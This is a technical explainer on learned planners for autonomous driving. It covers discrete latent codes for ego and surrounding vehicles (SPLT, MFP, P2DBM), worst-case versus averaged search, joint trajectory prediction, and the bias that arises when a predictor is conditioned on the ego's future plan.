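But a low weight also weakens the pressure to use every code. Averaged over the log, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[D_{KL}(q(z|\tau)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(\tau;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

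The first part is the information that the code carries about the window. The second measures how unevenly the encoder uses the codes, where q(z) is the share of windows that get code z. Multiplying by β shrinks both. Villaflor expects the uniform prior to encourage the use of all combinations, but the penalty for leaving codes unused can be small. If the encoder spreads its windows evenly over only 5 of 8 world codes, the second part is log(8/5), or 0.47, and a β of 0.01 reduces the penalty to less than 0.005.

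The planner would still roll out the three unused codes, even though training would not have made their predictions realistic. SPLT's prior is the same on an empty road as at a busy junction, whereas L-MAP, by Luo and colleagues, learns a prior that depends on the current state and samples probable codes from it.

### Searching over pairs of codes

The planner chooses an action as follows:

1. Take the recent history of states and actions, ending with the current state.
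2. For each pair of an ego code i and a world code j, produce one rollout by running the two decoders in turn up to the horizon h.
3. Score each rollout by its predicted rewards plus the predicted return after the last step:

$$\hat R_{ij} = \sum_{n=0}^{h}\gamma^n \hat r_{t+n} + \gamma^{h+1}\hat R_{t+h+1}$$

4. For each ego code, find the lowest score over all world codes.
5. Pick the ego code whose lowest score is highest, and execute its first action:

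$$i^* = \arg\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}$$

6. Observe the new state and start again.

The lead-car test illustrates this rule. The ego's reward is the distance it covers, minus 100 if it crashes. Suppose there are two ego codes and two world codes, with the following made-up returns, which ignore discounting.

| Ego code | Lead car brakes | Lead car speeds up | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
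| Follow closely | −40 | 92 | −40 | 92 |
| Keep distance | 62 | 84 | 62 | 84 |

An ego that follows closely and crashes after 60 metres earns 60 − 100 = −40. SPLT compares the minimums, −40 for following closely and 62 for keeping its distance, and chooses the latter. Because of the optimism bias, a planner that takes the best rollout overall picks the one that earns 92 and follows closely.

The choice lasts for only one step. If the lead car speeds up, the next search starts with that car already pulling away. Provided the model has learned that such a car seldom brakes, all the world codes will predict a growing gap. Following closely might then have a minimum of 88, against 84 for keeping distance, so the ego car would move closer. Villaflor describes the resulting behaviour as opportunistic in safe situations and cautious in dangerous ones.

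Taking the minimum protects the ego only against the futures that the codes produce. Without the "brakes" column, the minimums are 92 and 84, so SPLT follows closely and crashes whenever the lead car brakes. The same happens with eight world codes if they all make the lead car speed up, because the rule does not check whether a future is missing.

A false future causes the opposite error by making the planner too cautious. If one world code wrongly predicts a collision for every ego code that moves forward, standing still has the best worst-case value. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) tested SPLT independently in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* and found that it stood still in many scenes.

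### Results in the lead-car test

In this test the two cars move along a single line for 10 seconds. The ego car starts at a random speed between 7.5 and 10 metres per second, and the lead car starts 10 to 20 metres ahead at the same speed. The ego car can brake by at most 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. It has to leave room before it is clear whether the lead car will brake. The log contains about 100,000 steps from car-following controllers that range from timid to reckless.

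For these runs, SPLT had 4 world codes and 8 ego codes. Villaflor tested each method with three separately trained models on 100 runs each:

| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
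| Imitation of the log | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest return in the log | 28.5 | 50% |

SPLT almost matched the best controller in the log, which averaged 78.6, without information about which controller that was. Decision Transformer reached 73.4 with a hand-tuned target, but Villaflor considered the best target arbitrary and hard to find without trial runs.

Villaflor and colleagues also changed the search rule while keeping the same trained models. When the planner took the maximum over world codes instead of the minimum, its return fell from 78.5 to 46.6, below plain imitation. Both planners could choose from the same predicted futures, so the drop comes entirely from the search rule.

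The same comparison gives indirect evidence about coverage. SPLT never crashed, so its world codes must have included braking futures often enough to keep the ego back. It also nearly matched the best controller. If every code had made the lead car brake, the ego would probably have hung back when the road was clear and earned less. Villaflor and colleagues state that the world model predicts both behaviours, but they report no measure of coverage, such as the share of runs in which some code came close to what the lead car did. Coverage is also easy to achieve in this test, because the model has four codes for two equally common behaviours.

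### Results in the CARLA simulator

The larger driving tests used CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic lights and other vehicles. In its NoCrash benchmark, a car must reach a destination in a suburban town without a collision or a traffic infraction. Villaflor and colleagues trained on about 300,000 steps of dense traffic in one town and tested on 25 routes in another. They gave the planner a known route and accurate perception, so they tested only its decisions.

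The second test was a modified version of the CARLA Leaderboard, which has longer routes, lane changes and highways. Its main measure, the driving score, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The training data was about 1.2 million steps driven by an existing autopilot. SPLT used 8 world codes and 4 ego codes in both benchmarks.

One comparison method was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates from the log how much return each action leads to, then learns to imitate the better actions without predicting any futures. The 2024 thesis gives new results for SPLT and imitation but leaves out IQL.

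| Method | NoCrash success, 2022 | NoCrash success, 2024 | Leaderboard score, 2022 | Leaderboard score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 99.7% | 68.5 | 52.4 |
| Imitation | 95.3% | 97.7% | 51.7 | 46.4 |
| IQL | 99.0% | – | 66.5 | – |

Three trained models with four runs on each route give 300 runs per method, so the 2022 NoCrash figures correspond to 11 failures for SPLT, 14 for imitation and 3 for IQL. The three-failure gap between SPLT and imitation is too small to show that planning helped. Imitation does not use predicted futures and still completed 95% of the runs, so few runs can have depended on which futures the codes covered. The comparison with Trajectory Transformer is more informative. In the thesis, Trajectory Transformer succeeded in 87.0% of runs, about ten points below imitation, and Villaflor suspects that optimism bias caused the extra collisions and infractions.

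SPLT beat imitation on the Leaderboard by 17 points in 2022 and by 6 in 2024. The 6-point gap is about the size of the standard deviation between training runs, which was 5.8 points for SPLT and 6.9 for imitation. Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target scored 51.0, close to SPLT, but varied by 12.5 points. SPLT scored 16 points lower in the thesis than in the original paper. Because scores can shift this much, the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than any single score. The autopilot that produced the training data scored 84.6, far above every method that learned from it.

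### What the planner could observe

In NoCrash, the state consists of six numbers: the ego's heading error, its distance from the lane centre, its speed, the distance to the car ahead, that car's speed, and the distance to a red light. The world codes therefore have to cover only one other vehicle and the lights. When no car is ahead, the maximum sensing range and maximum speed replace that car's distance and speed. A car that turns into the ego's lane appears as a sudden drop in the distance to the car ahead. A world code can represent that drop, but the model has no variable for the side street the car came from, so it cannot use the car's approach to predict the drop.

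The Leaderboard version adds the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles in the four diagonal directions, but Villaflor still traces many of SPLT's failures to vehicles coming from the side, or from behind in another lane. In one example, the ego starts a lane change and collides with a faster car coming up behind in the target lane. He concludes that the ego could hardly have anticipated such a car from this state, especially one moving at a very different speed from its own. Adding more codes would not solve the problem, because the codes represent different continuations of the recorded state, which leaves out most of what distinguishes a dangerous car from a harmless one.

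SPLT was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. It did poorly on the medium-replay logs, which contain everything a learning robot did on the way to moderate skill. The environment in these tasks is almost deterministic, so the worst-case search has little to guard against. The variety comes from the robot's own behaviour, which changed throughout its training. SPLT's codes, which are only a few binary digits long, may be too short to separate the better movements in such a log from the many poor ones.

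### How far ahead the rollouts reach

The CARLA planner looks 5 steps ahead. The simulator ran at 5 frames per second for NoCrash and 10 for the Leaderboard. Villaflor and colleagues' set-up implies that each step is one frame, though they do not say so. Li and colleagues, who modelled their state and action format on SPLT's, use one step per frame at 10 frames per second. If SPLT also uses one step per frame, its rollouts cover one second in NoCrash and half a second on the Leaderboard.

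Other drivers' intentions have little time to affect where their cars go in such a short rollout. After half a second, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared is 0.75 metres behind one that keeps its speed, and after one second it is 3 metres behind. SPLT averaged 2.79 metres per second in NoCrash, so at that speed a rollout covers less than 3 metres of its route. Few collisions will happen within the rollout unless the cars are already close.

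Most of the score comes from the last term, the predicted return beyond the horizon. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the six rewards in the score add up to 5.9, out of a total of 100. A world code that stands for braking therefore affects the score mainly through the return that the decoder predicts after the last step.

The world decoder learns this return by squared error, so it predicts an average. It can predict different returns for two futures only if their codes or predicted states differ, and the encoder assigns the codes from the training window alone. If two cars behave alike throughout the window and differ only afterwards, the codes don't reflect that difference. Suppose that, after such a window, following closely returns 80 in nine cases out of ten and −40 in the tenth. The decoder predicts 68. If keeping distance always returns 65, SPLT follows closely,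 although its rule is meant to prepare for the worst case, because it takes the minimum only over the differences that the codes capture and averages over the rest.

The predicted return also assumes that the ego vehicle will keep driving as the drivers in the log did. If the log comes from an autopilot that always brakes in time, close following looks safe because the autopilot's later braking prevented crashes. The planner replans at every step and may also brake in time, but the predicted return doesn't account for whether it would.

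This limits what the CARLA results can show about whether the planner's codes represent intentions. The planner could do well because its world codes separate other drivers' behaviour, or because its learned return estimate is higher when the car keeps a safe gap, and a planner without codes could use such an estimate too. Replacing the minimum with a maximum in CARLA would show how much the choice among world codes matters there. Comparing each recorded future with the nearest of the eight predicted ones over several seconds would measure coverage directly.

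### What later work kept and changed

Researchers have since used SPLT as a baseline and changed several of its parts. In I-TAP, Luo and colleagues sample a limited set of probable codes and outcomes before the search begins and store them as a tree. The search then averages over the sampled outcomes. An improbable future has little effect on that average, whereas in SPLT one bad rollout can decide an ego code's score.

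*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) addresses planners that, like SPLT, cannot plan for decisions that depend on what the agent will observe later. Its method, Contingent Latent Planning, adds three parts to an existing world model without retraining it. One samples several possible futures, another estimates the expected time to the goal, and the third lets the plan branch according to what the agent observes.

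The time estimate matters when an outcome cannot be undone. An agent that has fallen may be close to its goal by the model's internal measure of distance but unable to reach it. The method counts such a run as taking the full length of the episode, which is 50 blocks of actions in one example. A planner that branched on observations would give the ego credit for edging forward at the junction.

The most direct successor to SPLT, from the same group, is *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (Villaflor, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the discrete codes, the step-by-step exchange between the ego and its surroundings, and the rule that a code stays fixed for the whole rollout. It averages over sampled futures instead of taking the minimum. It also describes each nearby vehicle separately, by its position, size and speed, and gives every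 vehicle its own code.

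## What changes when every surrounding vehicle has a code of its own?

SPLT's single world code needs a separate value for every combination of behaviours around the ego, such as "the first car yields and the second turns off". The model can learn that value only from recordings in which both happened together. With a code for each vehicle, the model learns "yields" from every recorded car that yielded, and the planner can combine it with any behaviour of any other car.

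The problem is again the number of combinations, K^N for K codes and N vehicles. Motion predictors often give each vehicle six possible paths, so ten vehicles have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, joint futures. Luo, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *JFP* that ordinary scenes can contain dozens or hundreds of road users, so no program can list every joint future.

Many of the combinations also make no sense. The JFP paper gives the example of two cars approaching an intersection, each equally likely to go straight or turn left. Two of the four combinations are infeasible. A model that predicts each car separately still gives each combination a probability of one quarter, because it doesn't link one car's choice to the other's.

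### Multiple Futures Prediction

Multiple Futures Prediction (MFP; Tang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), the traffic model that influenced SPLT, gives each vehicle a code that can stand for an intention, such as turning left, or a style, such as driving aggressively. The model outputs a probability for each of a vehicle's K codes, based on the scene so far. It draws one code per vehicle at the start and keeps it for the whole prediction, because Tang and Salakhutdinov expect such intentions to last for the roughly five seconds that motion predictors usually cover.

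The model then moves all the vehicles forward together, one step at a time. At each step, each vehicle's network takes in that vehicle's code and the positions just predicted for all vehicles, and outputs a normal distribution over its next position. It does not receive the other vehicles' codes. Tang and Salakhutdinov argue that this is realistic, since a driver can infer another driver's intention only from how the car moves. As with SPLT's ego codes, one code can produce different paths depending on what the other cars do, so the model can represent more variety with fewer codes.

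The probability that the model gives to a recorded future Y, given the past X, is

$$p(Y\mid X)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z^n=k\mid X)\prod_{\delta}p(y^n_\delta\mid Y_{<\delta},z^n=k,X)$$

where y^n_δ is the position of vehicle n at step δ and Y_{<δ} contains the earlier positions of all vehicles. Each vehicle has its own sum because, given those earlier positions, its next position depends on no code except its own. With ten vehicles and five codes, the formula has 50 terms, where a sum over all combinations would have almost 10 million. This saving applies only to scoring a recorded future. A planner that has to generate futures still faces every combination.

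SPLT needs an encoder to guess which code fits a recording. MFP has fewer than ten codes per vehicle, so it can work out the answer with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the model considers "go straight" and "stop" equally likely, and that the recorded path has a probability density of 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The posterior probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. Training computes them with the current parameters θ′, then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

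$$Q(\theta,\theta')=\sum_{Z}p(Z\mid Y,X;\theta')\,\log p(Y,Z\mid X;\theta)$$

where Z stands for the codes of all vehicles. Both codes' predictions move towards the recorded path, "go straight" with a weight of 0.8 and "stop" with a weight of 0.2. The network that predicts the codes' probabilities moves towards 0.8 and 0.2 as well. This is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with hidden categories. It involves no random draw of a code, so it does not need the biased slope estimate that SPLT uses.

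The published training algorithm, however, gives every vehicle the same code in each rollout, and *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that the released program does too. This is harmless if the model receives the other vehicles' recorded positions, because their codes then have no effect on the prediction. It matters when vehicles respond to each other's predicted positions, as they did in the last 100,000 of the 300,000 training updates on highway data. With four codes and ten vehicles, such rollouts include only 4 of about a million possible combinations of codes.

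### How many codes a vehicle needs

Tang and Salakhutdinov first tested MFP on a scripted intersection in the CARLA simulator, where they knew every possible behaviour. One car approaches while two others cross. The script makes the approaching car randomly speed up and turn right in front of another car, slow down and turn right behind it, or stop for both. One of the crossing cars also randomly goes straight or turns right.

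The table shows how the results changed with the number of codes. The second set of results comes from NGSIM recordings of two Californian highways, where the model was given three seconds of traffic and predicted the next five. The last row comes from a larger CARLA dataset with five vehicles, in a town that was not in the training data. Lower numbers are better in every row. The negative log-likelihood measures how little probability the model gave to what happened.

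| | 1 code | 2 codes | 3 codes | 4 codes | 5 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted intersection, negative log-likelihood | 5.23 | 3.37 | 1.72 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Highway, 1 second ahead, negative log-likelihood | 0.73 | −0.32 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| Highway, 5 seconds ahead, negative log-likelihood | 4.26 | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.76 |
| Five vehicles in a new town, squared error in m² | 0.457 | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.389 |

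At the intersection, the second and third codes brought most of the gain, but a fourth still helped, probably because all vehicles share the same codes. Together, the cars had four behaviours: a fast right turn, a slow right turn, stopping and going straight. With three codes, the model used one for going straight, one for stopping and one for both kinds of right turn. The codes therefore need to cover the behaviours of all the vehicles, even if each vehicle has only two or three.

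Adding a fifth code made no difference at the intersection but made predictions worse on the other two datasets. In the new town, the error was a third higher than with four codes. A model with five codes could match one with four by leaving a code unused, so the decline must come from training and not from a limit on what the model can represent. Tang and Salakhutdinov do not explain the decline.

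The highway results also suggest that the codes did more to improve the probabilities than to widen the range of predicted futures. The position error five seconds ahead was 3.83 metres with one code and 3.78 metres with four, even though the four-code figure uses the best of five sampled futures. If the samples had included distinct manoeuvres that the single prediction missed, the best of them should have been noticeably closer.

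### Planning with MFP

Tang and Salakhutdinov also used MFP to plan a left turn across two oncoming cars. When they made the oncoming cars 10 metres per second faster than in training, the planner crashed in none of 100 trials, while two model-free reinforcement learning methods crashed in 6 and 15.

Rhinehart and colleagues got much worse results when they tested MFP on left turns, right turns and overtaking, where another driver might or might not make room. They gave MFP five codes per car and paired each of the ego's five predicted paths with each of the other car's five, for 25 joint futures. The planner chose the ego path from the joint future with the best probability-weighted cost. In each scenario, it drove as quickly as an expert without a near-collision in 9 of 30 runs.

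That rule may be much of the problem. It chooses the other car's path along with the ego's, which is optimism bias again. Rhinehart and colleagues call it overconfident. On left turns, a planner that used their own model but also chose both cars' movements got the same score, 9 of 30. They considered choosing the ego path with the best worst case, but found this alternative too sensitive to errors in MFP's predictions. In his thesis, Villaflor also lists MFP among the methods that do not properly evaluate a plan against the range of possible responses.

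### Anchor embeddings and winner-takes-all training

The 2024 planner by Villaflor and colleagues, which the thesis calls P2DBM, keeps one fixed code per vehicle but changes how the model learns the codes and how the planner uses them. SPLT's state is only six numbers, while P2DBM's includes up to 100 vehicles within 50 metres, along with road points, traffic lights, pedestrians, stop signs and the ego vehicle's goal.

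A transformer turns each vehicle and its surroundings into a list of numbers. The model then adds one of eight learned lists of the same length, called anchor embeddings, and a decoder converts the sum into a predicted path. Each anchor corresponds to one code, so the model predicts eight paths for every vehicle in one pass. The ego has its own set of anchors, and all the other vehicles share a second set.

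The anchors are the same in every scene. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that this helps a code keep its meaning when the planner reruns the model after each predicted step. If the anchors depended on the scene, code 3 could mean yielding at one step and overtaking at the next.

The model learns by winner-takes-all training, without an encoder or a divergence term. Each recording changes only the prediction closest to the recorded path. Suppose the oncoming car ends up either 0 or 8 metres from the centre of its lane, and the model has two codes that start by predicting 3 and 5 metres. A recording with the car at 0 moves the prediction of 3 towards 0, and a recording with the car at 8 moves the prediction of 5 towards 8. Over many recordings the two predictions settle at 0 and 8, although a code whose prediction is never the closest is not corrected. The model also outputs a probability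 for each code, which it learns by predicting which code will be closest.

MFP's training would divide each correction between the codes, for example 0.8 and 0.2, whereas winner-takes-all gives the whole correction to one code. SPLT's training penalizes the use of separate codes, so it can merge futures that differ only slightly, while winner-takes-all has no such penalty.

### One code for the whole scene

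A small change to winner-takes-all training gives a code that stands for a joint future of all the vehicles. Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Transformer*, built a predictor that can train either way. Suppose that it makes two numbered predictions for each of two cars, with these made-up errors in metres:

| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 5 |
| Car B | 6 | 3 |
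| Both cars | 7 | 8 |

If training picks the prediction with the lowest error for each car separately, it might correct prediction 1 for car A and prediction 2 for car B. If it picks one prediction for the whole scene, it adds the cars' errors together and corrects the prediction with the lowest total, say prediction 1, for both cars. Prediction 1 then describes a future in which the two paths fit together, and the number of futures no longer grows with the number of vehicles.

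Ngiam and colleagues compared separate winners with a scene-wide winner on pairs of interacting road users recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. For separate winners, they combined the two road users' six predicted paths into all 36 possible pairs and kept the six pairs with the highest product of probabilities. For vehicles, the best of six joint futures had an average error of 2.08 metres with separate winners and 1.76 metres with a scene-wide winner. In the JFP paper's measurements on the same type of data, predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 0.091 with separate winners and 0.046 with a scene-wide winner.

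The scene-wide version does worse when many road users are present. If four cars can each go straight or turn off independently, there are 16 joint futures, and six scene codes can match at most six of them. Two codes per car can produce all 16. The JFP paper also reports that, when the models had to predict everyone in the scene, switching Scene Transformer to scene-wide winners roughly halved the overlaps but raised the average error in each road user's final position from 0.81 to 1.58 metres. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the same trade-off in models of pedestrians, where separate predictions are easier to scale and joint predictions are more consistent.

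As a compromise, JFP keeps six paths per vehicle and learns a score for how well each pair of paths fits together, but only for vehicles whose most likely paths come close to each other. Even if all ten vehicles in a scene interacted, it would need 1,620 scores (45 pairs of vehicles × 36 pairs of paths), compared with 60 million joint futures. Adding the pair scores to the predictor reduced the overlap measure from 0.99 to 0.79 and barely changed the final position error, which was 0.76 metres with them and 0.74 without.

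Training with a scene-wide winner does not guarantee better joint predictions. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods using the same basic network on Argoverse 2, a large dataset of recorded driving. Combining each vehicle's separate predictions gave a final error of 2.46 metres for the best of six joint futures. Changing only the training loss to a scene-wide winner raised the error slightly to 2.52 metres but halved the computing time. Giving each of the six futures its own decoder as well lowered the error to 2.32 metres, and letting the futures exchange information lowered it further to 2.20 metres. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making each joint future depend on the ones before it, so that later ones can cover something different. This method won Waymo's 2025 challenge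 for predicting interactions.

P2DBM keeps a separate winner for each vehicle. It therefore relies on the step-by-step rollout to make the vehicles' behaviour consistent.

### Testing eight ego codes against sampled traffic

In training, the model predicts each vehicle's whole path at once. These paths are open-loop, meaning that nothing the ego does later in the prediction can change them. The planner uses the same model without retraining, but runs it one step at a time. It moves each vehicle only the first step along its predicted path, then runs the model again on the new scene. A car behind the ego can then slow down once the ego has moved in front of it.

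Villaflor and colleagues found that training on whole paths still improves one-step predictions. This is probably because a car about to yield hardly differs from one that is not over a single step, so training only on single steps would do little to make the model give them separate codes.

The planner then chooses an action as follows:

1. For each of the eight ego codes, draw eight sets of codes for the surrounding vehicles. Each vehicle's code comes from the probabilities that the model gives for that vehicle.
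2. Roll out the resulting 64 futures, keeping every code fixed.
3. Add up the discounted rewards along each rollout.
4. Average the eight totals for each ego code and choose the code with the highest average.
5. Pass the first step of the ego's predicted path to a controller that steers and accelerates, then plan again.

Because each rollout contains every vehicle's position and size, the program can check directly for collisions. Villaflor and colleagues' hand-written reward penalises collisions, straying from the lane centre, running red lights and departing from the speed limit. In the merging tests, the penalty for a collision is 20 times the penalty for standing still for one step. SPLT learned both its reward and its estimate of the return beyond the horizon. P2DBM avoids errors in those estimates, but its score includes only what happens within the rollout.

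Averaging can also lead to different choices from SPLT's worst-case rule. Suppose merging earns 9 in seven of eight sampled futures and −15 in the other, where the ego vehicle crashes, while waiting earns 3 in all eight. P2DBM merges because the average return is 6, while SPLT would wait because the worst return from merging is −15.

### Merging into dense traffic

Villaflor and colleagues designed ten merging scenarios in CARLA and ran each with 20 random arrangements of traffic. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal without an infraction, and standing still for a long time counts as an infraction. They added this condition because earlier benchmarks mostly measured collisions, so a car could score well by driving too cautiously to merge.

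The training data was 100,000 samples from a rule-based driver whose settings varied at random. The results for the learned methods are averages over three trained models.

| Method | Success | Stuck for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| P2DBM | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Same model, open-loop predictions | 78.3% | 20.5% |
| Same network, continuous latent variables | 71.8% | 24.3% |
| PlanT, an existing imitation method | 67.2% | 30.7% |
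| Same network trained with one code, imitation | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Same model, most probable ego code, no search | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Best setting of the rule-based driver | 85.5% | 1.5% |
| Rule-based driver that produced the data | 68.0% | 12.5% |

The imitation version of P2DBM has the same eight ego codes but always follows the most probable one, so comparing the two shows how much the search helps. The imitation version got stuck in almost half of its runs. Learning eight codes instead of one helped only when the planner compared them. Villaflor and colleagues conclude that the common behaviours in the data were very cautious. P2DBM tests every ego code, however improbable, so it could find and use the rarer behaviour of pushing into a gap.

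P2DBM also beat the driver it learned from. The best rule-based setting rarely got stuck but crashed in 13.0% of runs, while about 1% of the learned planner's runs neither succeeded nor got stuck. With open-loop predictions, the planner could not foresee that another car would slow down to let it in, so it waited more often than the full planner but crashed no more often.

The gains were smaller on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic. Villaflor and colleagues noticed that methods could avoid many difficult situations there by driving well below the speed limit. The original autopilot had aimed for 4 metres per second, so they collected 440,000 new training samples from one that drove at the limit and retrained PlanT on the same data.

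| Method | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2DBM | 51.0 | 89.2% | 0.582 |
| Imitation, most probable ego code | 48.4 | 83.3% | 0.603 |
| Autopilot that produced the data | 44.6 | 84.0% | 0.546 |
| PlanT | 37.1 | 86.1% | 0.457 |

The infraction multiplier starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. P2DBM leads imitation by 2.6 points, which equals the standard error of the imitation result. P2DBM completed more of each route but committed slightly more infractions. Long routes include many stretches where following the most probable behaviour works well, so they test the codes less than merging does.

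### Discrete codes compared with continuous ones

The comparison with the continuous version in the merging tests is the most direct evidence that discrete codes help. Villaflor and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with Gaussian latent variables and the same transformer design as P2DBM. It planned by sampling these variables for the ego and the other vehicles, with as many samples as P2DBM has combinations, so both used the same amount of computation. Its success rate was 71.8%, compared with 96.5% for P2DBM.

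The proposed explanation is that a few random samples will often miss a useful behaviour. Suppose 5% of the continuous samples make the ego merge assertively. The probability that eight draws include none of these is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A planner with a discrete code for assertive merging tests it every time. The same reasoning explains why the continuous version got stuck in 24.3% of runs.

The comparison does not fully isolate the type of code, because the discrete model was trained with winner-takes-all and the continuous one with a variational bound, and only the discrete planner listed all of the ego's options. Villaflor and colleagues say that the discrete codes gave more diverse predictions, but they do not report a measure of diversity. Other work suggests that the advantage comes more from the search than from the predictions. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that continuous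 latent variables gave the lowest position error on recorded traffic, 2.01 metres compared with 2.20 for their best method with a fixed set of six futures. But the continuous model's predicted vehicles collided more often, at a rate of 0.0153 compared with 0.0085.

Continuous variables can also work well in planning when the search is better suited to them. Rhinehart and colleagues' planner improves the plan by adjusting the ego vehicle's continuous variables step by step, averaging over samples of the other driver's variables. It matched an expert's speed without a near-collision in 82 of 90 runs, but each run had only one other vehicle. That test did not include P2DBM, and Villaflor and colleagues did not run Rhinehart's planner on their merging scenarios.

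### Which responses the planner leaves out

P2DBM lists every code for the ego vehicle but only samples codes for the others. With eight codes for each of ten surrounding vehicles, there are 8¹⁰ joint futures, more than a billion, and the planner tests each ego code against eight of them. If a nearby driver has a 10% chance of refusing to yield, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight samples miss it. If the driver has a 1% chance of refusing, that rises to 92%. The planner draws new samples at every step, so it may still find a risk it missed earlier in time to brake. SPLT checks all of its world codes in every search, but it has at most 16 for the whole scene.

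The planner also draws each vehicle's code independently. If two cars reach a junction together and each has an even chance of going first, both get the "go" code in a quarter of the samples and both get the "wait" code in another quarter. The rollout can partly correct this, because each car's next step depends on where the other has just moved, but only if the model has learned how a driver with the "go" code responds when the other car also goes.

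The driving tests barely test either weakness, because rules control the other cars. According to CARLA's documentation, its *Traffic Manager* plans a path for each car, checks for possible collisions, traffic lights, stop signs and priority at junctions, and then computes the car's movement. Users can set a minimum distance and a target speed, or make a car ignore others. In the merging tests, Villaflor and colleagues varied the minimum distance and the target speed at random. Neither setting makes a car speed up to close a gap because the ego vehicle wants to enter it. Eight codes may easily cover this narrow range of responses, so the 96.5% success rate is weak evidence of how the planner would perform among human drivers.

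## Do the predicted agents react to the planner as real agents would?

In the CARLA merging tests, the other cars followed rules that usually made them brake when the ego vehicle pulled in front of them, so a model that expected every driver to yield would seldom have been wrong. On real roads, some drivers close the gap instead. A planner has to learn from recordings how often they do this, and in most recordings the ego vehicle merged only when merging looked safe.

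### What drivers did and what they would do

Suppose a log contains 100 moments when the ego wants to move into a lane just ahead of another car. In 50 of them, the other driver has decided to make room. The ego senses this and merges in 45 of those cases, but it merges in only 5 of the other 50. Suppose also that a driver who has not decided to make room still brakes for a merging car 40% of the time.

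| | Driver has decided to make room | Driver has not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the log | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ego merged | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Driver gave way in those merges | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| Drivers who would give way if the ego always merged | 50 | 20 | 70 |

Drivers gave way in 94% of the recorded merges, but they would give way only 70% of the time if the ego merged in every case. A planner needs the 70%, because it is considering the merge whatever the other driver has decided. If it uses the 94%, it puts the risk of a conflict at 6% when the risk is 30%. In symbols,

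$$P(y\mid m)=\sum_w P(y\mid m,w)\,P(w\mid m)$$

$$P(y\mid do(m))=\sum_w P(y\mid m,w)\,P(w)$$

Here y means that the other driver gives way, m means that the ego merges, and w indicates whether the other driver has decided to make room. The notation do(m), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that something outside the situation makes the ego merge. The two sums differ only in how they weight w. Drivers who had decided to make room account for 90% of the recorded merges but only half of all cases.

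The two probabilities are equal if the model's input shows w, for instance because the other car has already slowed. They differ when w is missing from the input, for instance because the driver waved the ego in and the log does not record the gesture, or because the driver starts to slow only after the ego plans.

### When the predictor knows the whole plan

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) call the first kind of prediction conditional and the second interventional. They compared the two in a simulation where a human-driven car and a robot car approach the same crossing point. Each is 15 metres away, with the human car travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. Whichever car would arrive sooner has the right of way, and the other aims to stop. At first the human car has the right of way, because it would arrive after 1.9 seconds and the robot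 after 3. The robot then considers accelerating hard to 10 metres per second, which would get it there after 1.75 seconds, just before the human car.

Given the robot's plan to accelerate, the model predicted that the human car would always yield and the two would never collide. In the simulated traffic, a car accelerates like that mostly when the other car is yielding, so the robot's acceleration counts as evidence that the human has yielded. When Tang and colleagues had the robot carry out the plan, the human car sometimes went first. When it did yield, it began braking much later than predicted, because a real driver can respond only to what the robot has already done.

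They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, an existing latent-variable predictor, using nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The ego's planned path enters that model in three places. The decoder receives it one step at a time, which is sound. The encoder receives the whole path, but only during training. The network that outputs the probabilities of the latent values also receives the whole path, and the planner uses that network. The end of a six-second plan can therefore change the model's prediction of how another car will move in the first second.

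To measure the effect, Tang and colleagues split the ego's path into three parts and used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a gain among the inputs that produced it. The table shows how much each part reduced the error in other road users' predicted positions two seconds ahead.

| Part of the ego's path | Original model | Model without the third input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
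| 2 to 4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

About 40% of the original model's gain came from ego movements that had not happened yet. The gains are small on average and vary widely between scenes, probably because most recorded scenes involve little interaction. But using these future movements improves standard scores. Compared with a model that was not given the ego's plan, the original improved the negative log-likelihood by 13.4% and the corrected version by 4.8%.

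Many researchers have nevertheless evaluated predictors this way. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) introduced models that receive one car's whole future path and predict the other cars' paths. This lowered prediction error by about 10%. The paper acknowledges that such a model cannot separate correlation from causation. At a traffic light, for example, one car's movement is a sign that the light is green, so the model predicts that other cars will move too, although the first car did not cause them to.

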